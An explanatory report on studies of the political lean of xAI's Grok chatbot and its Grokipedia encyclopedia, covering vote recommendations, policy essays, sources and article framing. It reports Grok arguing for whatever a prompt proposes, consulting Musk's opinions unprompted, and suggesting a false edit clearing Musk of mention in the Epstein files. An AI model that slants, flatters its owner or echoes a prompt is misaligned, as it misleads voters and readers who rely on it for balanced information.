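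On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts that scored +2, one at +1, 25 at 0, 17 at −1 and 20 at −2. The researchers left out its three refusals. Grok averaged −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 and the others −0.03. Grok was also more supportive than the others of banning burqas in public, deporting immigrants for minor offences and allowing life sentences for teenagers.

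Some of this may come from Grok's tendency to argue for whatever a prompt proposes. Even the prompts that the researchers call neutral could invite support, such as a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and Grok tended to provide it. On 50 of the 107 proposals, at least half of its texts argued only in favour. This tendency could raise its scores on harsh criminal penalties without any conservative lean, but it can't explain why Grok mostly opposed a third legal gender.

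Across all the issues, Grok was about equally close to the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates, while the other five models were closest to the Social Democrats. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant, and people had not yet finished checking the classifier. The study is better evidence that Grok leans conservative on gender, and probably on migration and crime, than that it is closer to any one party.

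### Picking candidates

The most lopsided result came from Convovo, an AI research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, it asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. Convovo told the models to give one name, without hedging or listing both sides. It used the API with web search on and asked about each race three times.

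Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026). The models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races. Each usually picked the same party even in districts that leaned heavily the other way. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

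The percentages leave out refusals and votes for minor candidates. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 林 (2026) analyzed Convovo's public data and found that Grok refused 375 of 1,437 times. It named a major-party candidate 1,038 times, 952 of them Republicans. Both chatbots still tilt strongly when every answer is counted, with Grok recommending a Republican about 66% of the time and GPT recommending a Democrat about 75% of the time.

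Grok had given the opposite advice a year earlier. When a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) showed it a ballot with California's Proposition 50, a redistricting measure that Democrats supported, Grok recommended a yes vote and attributed the recommendation to its "truth-seeking view". This is an anecdote about an older version, but it shows that Convovo's result doesn't apply to every version of Grok.

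OpenAI replied that the API "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. Convovo had also found that both companies' consumer apps refused the question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an independent audit by the Algorithms+Elections Project, supports OpenAI on this point. In the last days before the election, 160 Americans asked political questions from their own ChatGPT accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Parikh responds that simple prompts got both apps to recommend candidates, and that their choices largely matched his results. He also thinks the lean could influence answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in a race.

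### Why the Post and Convovo disagree

The Post's results suggest that Grok leans left, and Convovo's that it is close to a Republican loyalist. The two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | Washington Post | Convovo |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Grok version | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Question | Policy issues, in 30 words | Whom to vote for |
| Web search | None mentioned | On |
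| Both sides allowed | Yes | No |
| Result for Grok | 40% left-only, fewer right-only | 92% Republican among major-party picks |

xAI may simply have moved Grok to the right between the two versions. Without a run of both tests on the same version, nobody can rule that out. But the results could also come from a model whose views hadn't changed at all.

One possible explanation for this is the choice of issues. The Post fixed its questions in advance, including ones on taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and the death penalty. Convovo named only the race and let the model choose what to look up. Grok mostly searched for the candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT was more likely to search for health care and abortion. A model that is left of centre on health care and right of centre on immigration could lean left in the Post's test and still prefer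 Republicans in Convovo's. The Swedish results for Grok 4.3 make such a mixture plausible.

Grok's sources could also tilt its answers in the same direction. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. Grok also found nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. It is not obvious how these sources could have affected answers to the Post's short policy questions.

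A forced choice also exaggerates small preferences. A model that rated every Republican at 51 out of 100 and every Democrat at 49 would pick the Republican every time, even though its full assessments would read as balanced. The 92% therefore shows that Grok 4.7 was consistent, but not necessarily extreme. The Post's method has the opposite weakness, because it counts an answer that mentions both sides as balanced even if the answer clearly favours one.

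The Post's result is the better guide for someone who wants a short explanation of a policy, while Convovo's is better for a developer building a voting tool on Grok's API. Neither the Post nor Convovo tested ordinary use of Grok's consumer app or the @grok account on X, which is how most people use Grok.

### Where the lean comes from

The usual explanation for Grok's left-leaning answers is that it learned from the same text as its rivals. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia, which Musk calls "Wokeipedia". This fits the early results, in which Grok resembled other models. But training data doesn't fully determine a model's politics. Gemini presumably learned from much the same internet text, but it presented both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post.

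Grok may also have learned from rival models. Musk acknowledged in 2026 that xAI had used distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. If those outputs came from OpenAI's models, Grok could have picked up some of the slant that Musk founded xAI to escape. The Decoder offers this only as a possible reason for the Post's results. Distillation is hard to distinguish from shared training data, since both would make Grok sound like ChatGPT, and neither explains why Grok 4.7 picked Republicans.

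The best evidence on Grok's rightward moves concerns system prompts, because the Times changed them and saw the answers change. System prompts may also have affected Convovo's test. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that Convovo had not written and could not see or remove. Parikh called them potential "hidden instructions", but they could also just be directions for using the search tool.

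xAI may have trained Grok to lean right on some subjects. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention because Grok gave the Post an exclusively right-leaning answer on trans rights, in line with Musk's public position. The Swedish results on gender make it less likely that this answer was a fluke, but they don't show intent. Grok 4 had looked up Musk's opinions in July 2025, apparently without being told to, and a later model could have picked up his views in a similar way.

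Parikh attributes Grok's lean to "the search pattern" and GPT's to the model itself. He tried 30 races with search off and the candidates' names supplied. Grok refused to choose in 27 of them and picked the Democrat in the other three, while GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican. In a run of all 479 races, Grok similarly refused all three times in 441 of them, according to 林.

But these runs also listed the candidates and their parties, which the original question had not done, and the party labels may have made Grok's answers more cautious. And even if search pushes Grok towards Republicans, the model writes its own search terms. Its focus on immigration and crime has to come from its training or its instructions, so search may pass on a lean that Grok already has.

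X is the most obvious possible source of political bias in Grok's answers, and Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested its effect more directly in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* During Japan's February 2026 election, they asked Grok 4.1 Fast to recommend a party to thousands of invented voters. One version could search only the web, and the other could also search X. On balance, access to X moved Grok's recommendations slightly to the left. Recommendations for the conservative Liberal Democratic Party fell by 1.4 percentage points and those for the Communists by 1.0, while those for the radical-left party Reiwa rose by 1.9.

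This comes close to isolating the effect of searching X, because both versions used the same model and their prompts differed only in where Grok should search. But the effect may be specific to Japan, where candidates of every political persuasion use X, and American posts could well shift Grok's answers in the opposite direction. The comparison also can't measure the effect of X posts in Grok's training data, since both versions would have learned from them.

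## How Grokipedia differs politically from Wikipedia

Grokipedia is xAI's online encyclopedia, which Grok writes and edits. Its politics are easier to study than the chatbot's, because everyone sees the same articles and most of them have a Wikipedia counterpart. Most studies place Grokipedia to the right of Wikipedia, but the latest finds that Grokipedia also makes the most liberal politicians sound more liberal than Wikipedia does.

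### Why Musk built it and how it works

Musk still spoke fondly of Wikipedia in 2021, but by December 2024 he was calling it "Wokepedia" and urging people to stop donating. He objected partly to its sources, arguing that its trust in established news media made it "an extension of legacy media propaganda". In January 2025 he also attacked its account of a gesture he made at Trump's second inauguration, which many people thought resembled a Nazi salute.

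The idea for a rival to Wikipedia came up in September 2025 at a conference of the *All-In* podcast, where Musk explained how Grok drew on Wikipedia and other sources. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, complained that "Wikipedia is so biased, it's a constant war" and suggested publishing Grok's knowledge as "Grokipedia". Musk soon announced the project. Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* quotes his post, which called it "a necessary step towards the xAI goal of understanding the Universe". He launched the site on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles.

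Grok copied some articles from Wikipedia almost word for word, with a notice crediting the source, and rewrote others. Musk said the copying was intentional, because xAI had told Grok to start from Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content. Readers can't edit articles but can suggest changes through a form, and Grok approves or rejects them. Grok also suggests its own edits, and by January 2026 these outnumbered readers' suggestions.

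The reviews were fast at first, with a median decision time of about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the reviews stopped around 24 April 2026. Grok had stopped making its own edits too. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, and the article on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company had gone public in June.

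Updates resumed in September, and xAI released version 0.3 with a redesigned home page at the end of the month, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). The site had grown to more than 6 million articles by August. It received an estimated 6.7 million visits in June, and it also reaches people through other companies' chatbots. An analysis in March counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia.

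### Copied articles, rewritten articles and their sources

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole site, within days of its launch. They used a language model to score how similar in meaning each article's passages were to Wikipedia's. The 56% of articles that carried a notice crediting Wikipedia averaged 0.90, and the rest averaged 0.77.

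Grok had rewritten articles on contested subjects most often. Of 2,056 articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. For example, Wikipedia's account of media bias in the United States begins with the partisan newspapers of the 18th century, while Grokipedia defines the subject as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in major news outlets.

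The rewritten articles also relied on weaker sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have often debated, and they have blacklisted some of them. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. This comparison favours Wikipedia, because its editors try to avoid those sources. Triedman also does contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data. But Grokipedia's sources also scored lower on a separate set of reliability scores compiled from several expert ratings.

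The study's most publicised finding was that Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. The study's figures imply that Grokipedia had more than 40 million citations, so about one in a million was to Stormfront. Sites with very low reliability scores together made up 0.03% of citations. xAI evidently didn't screen out even a neo-Nazi forum, but Grokipedia rarely cites such sources.

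Studies differ on whether Grokipedia relies more on scholarly sources than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and two among Wikipedia's. A later paper summarizes Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) as finding that Grokipedia relied less than Wikipedia on peer-reviewed work. Both findings could be right, since academic sites can host work that hasn't been peer-reviewed.

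In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) looked at the politics of the news media that each encyclopedia cites. Each outlet had a score based on the politics of its social media audience. They started from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited articles and found 17,790 of them on Grokipedia, of which 34% were close to Wikipedia's version and 66% diverged.

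The sources in Grokipedia's near-copies of Wikipedia articles had barely changed. In the articles that diverged, the sources shifted to the right on average, most of all on religion and history, though many articles shifted left. The news outlets cited most in the diverging articles were still mainly left-leaning. The method can't detect slanted writing, because an article can cite the New York Times to attack it.

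### Framing and favour

Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, compared the wording of only six pairs of articles, on abortion, cannabis, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. A classifier trained on newspaper articles scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most articles on both sites averaged on the left side of the scale, but Grokipedia's were further right on all six subjects. On four of them, Grokipedia's sentences also clustered more at the two extremes.

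Some of the classifier's decisions are questionable. It labelled as left-leaning a Grokipedia sentence about the death toll of the Sandy Hook school shooting and the renewed calls for federal action it prompted. The sentence is accurate, and an article on gun control could hardly leave the shooting out. A text can therefore score as left-leaning because of the events it covers.

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared the introductions of 395 pairs of articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The framing was mostly similar, but on US politics Grokipedia gave more praise and emphasized controversy less.

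The broadest study of praise and blame on the two sites is *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), an audit of articles about 1,394 people from around the world who served in government between 2016 and 2023. The audit gave each person the scores that political scientists had assigned to their party on nine dimensions, such as economics and gay rights. Four language models, which were not told the party scores, then rated both articles about each person on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour.

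Four AI models, including Grok 4, rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. The bias was more often favourable than hostile. All four rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok 4's ratings.

Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from parties on the economic right. A party position one standard deviation further right was associated with a rating 0.22 points higher, while Wikipedia showed no significant effect. Support for gay rights was associated with slightly higher ratings on Wikipedia (0.08 points) and slightly lower ones on Grokipedia (0.10 points). Both encyclopedias therefore tilted, but a politician's ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and only 6% in Wikipedia's.

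DeepSeek's model called 87% of articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so the 39% figure depends heavily on which models did the judging. The ranking of the two sites is more reliable, since all four models agreed on it. The prompt's definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's own policy, but removing the definition changed few ratings in a sample of 200 articles. Nobody has checked the ratings against those of human readers, who often disagreed with AI graders in Hall's study of chatbots.

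### A stretched political spectrum

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) asked whether Grokipedia favours Republicans or exaggerates whatever a politician stands for. They compared the biographies of 1,162 Democratic and Republican politicians in February 2026. They repeated the comparison with 1,614 politicians in November, five days after the midterm elections.

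For every sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. A biography's "lean" is the average of the first minus the average of the second. The "lean shift" is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's, so a positive shift means Grokipedia's author sounds more conservative.

The study's main example is Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once a heartbeat is detectable. Both encyclopedias report the signing and what the law prohibits, but Grokipedia's sentence begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

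Most sentences in a biography change much less than that. Averaged over the whole article, DeWine's lean was 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, a shift of 0.126. This was also the average shift for Republicans in February:

| | Republicans (572) | Democrats (590) |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies that moved right | 89% | 53% |
| Change in "supports conservatives" | +0.129 | +0.044 |
| Change in "supports liberals" | +0.002 | +0.043 |
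| Average lean shift | +0.126 | +0.001 |

Grokipedia's biographies of Democrats contained more partisan language from both sides than Wikipedia's did, and the two increases cancelled out. The November results for the same politicians were almost identical, although xAI appears to have rewritten much of the site in March.

Koch and Posztos then replaced party with a score based on how 1,022 of the politicians had voted in Congress, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). On both sites, politicians with more conservative voting records tended to have more conservative-sounding biographies. The slope was 0.437 on Grokipedia and 0.210 on Wikipedia, so a given difference in voting record went with about twice as large a difference in lean on Grokipedia.

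The same equation can support both "leans right" and "exaggerates both sides". Grokipedia's shift is about 0.067 plus 0.227 times the voting score:

- A conservative at +0.5 moves about 0.18 to the right.
- A politician at 0 moves about 0.07 to the right.
- A liberal at −0.3 hardly moves.
- A liberal at −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left.

Grokipedia shifts almost all Republicans to the right of where Wikipedia places them, while it shifts some Democrats left and others right. The party averages therefore suggest a rightward lean, but comparing the most liberal and most conservative politicians shows exaggeration in both directions. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum "rather than favoring a party". The stretching is uneven, however. In this example, a conservative politician moves more than three times as far as a liberal one who starts equally far from the center.

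They suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The audit by Vlahos and colleagues doesn't fit this well, because biographies of left-wing politicians should then have been as favourable as those of right-wing politicians. But that audit covered governments all over the world, and Grok may treat American politicians differently.

Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia helped candidates Musk had backed. His political committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in races involving 27 of the Republicans. Their biographies shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference could easily be chance. The result makes a large advantage for Musk's candidates unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. The comparison also doesn't test whether articles on issues follow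 his views.

The main weakness is that the classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone who does. Wikipedia's slope of 0.210 probably comes partly from accurate descriptions of politicians' positions, and Grokipedia may describe more of those positions. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, because the ratio was still around two where the articles were closest in length. Even the DeWine sentence is ambiguous, because "pro-life" is the anti-abortion movement's own term but also a fair description of what DeWine believes.

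### Errors, additions and balance

Some of Grokipedia's changes are wrong. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, found that the article on the singer Feist was a copy of Wikipedia's except for an added line, which cited a source published in 2017 for the claim that her father had died in May 2021.

Other errors have a political slant. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta reports that her Grokipedia entry falsely stated that her Stanford research team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The article on British politician Keir Starmer said he drew criticism as chief prosecutor for low prosecution rates in child sexual exploitation cases. Triedman and Mantzarlis point out that Musk had attacked Starmer over the same issue. Others had also criticized Starmer over it, so the overlap doesn't show that Grok took the charge from Musk.

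Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, found two Grokipedia entries about himself, one of which mixed up his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) calls the articles "terribly written and ridiculously long". But he also thinks that Grokipedia "adds new content and context that Wikipedia often lacks" and can provide balance, citing a section on criticisms of himself as an example. The entry on Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who has become one of its critics, contained correct information missing from Wikipedia, along with invented details and what Sanger (2025), in *Grokipedia*, calls "vague word salads".

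Musk's complaint about Wikipedia also has some support. Vlahos and colleagues cite earlier research that found a mild to moderate tendency in Wikipedia's articles to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative sentiment. Grokipedia's article on Wikipedia, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), gives a possible explanation: a neutral summary of reliable sources can still reproduce "institutional biases in academia and media". This objection is reasonable and would justify adding good conservative sources, but not citing InfoWars.

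### Open editing and a single automated author

Wikipedia keeps a public history of every article and a page where editors argue about it. A reader who suspects bias can see who wrote a sentence and what it replaced, and can change or challenge it. Mohammadi and Yasseri argue that this makes bias "visible and contestable", while Grokipedia hides it in the behaviour of a model. Koch and Posztos cite earlier research that found less bias in Wikipedia articles with more revisions, which suggests that the arguing helps reduce bias. Gildersleve (2025) similarly criticises Grokipedia as a "walled garden".

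Grokipedia publishes a log of suggested edits, but DiResta and Robertson found it unreliable. After the March rewrite, many suggestions that Grok had accepted appeared as rejected. The log marked nine of ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales as rejected, even though the article appeared to include them.

Grok also does a poor job of checking its own work. On 31 January 2026, it suggested adding to Musk's article that he had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. A batch released the day before had mentioned him several times. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited people's conversations with the Grok chatbot 1,050 times. In one conversation, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from its reply appeared in the opening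 section of his article.

Wikipedia's open editing doesn't guarantee that a slant will be corrected, because its editors are disproportionately young, white, Western and male, and may not notice a slant they share. An automated editor can also be quicker. Before its reviews stopped in April, Grok approved about three-quarters of suggested factual edits, including its own, often within minutes. xAI could in principle remove a slant from millions of articles at once, but it could add one just as easily, and readers have no way to overrule the company. After the reviews stopped, people with errors in their Grokipedia biographies had to wait until September for Grok to consider a correction.
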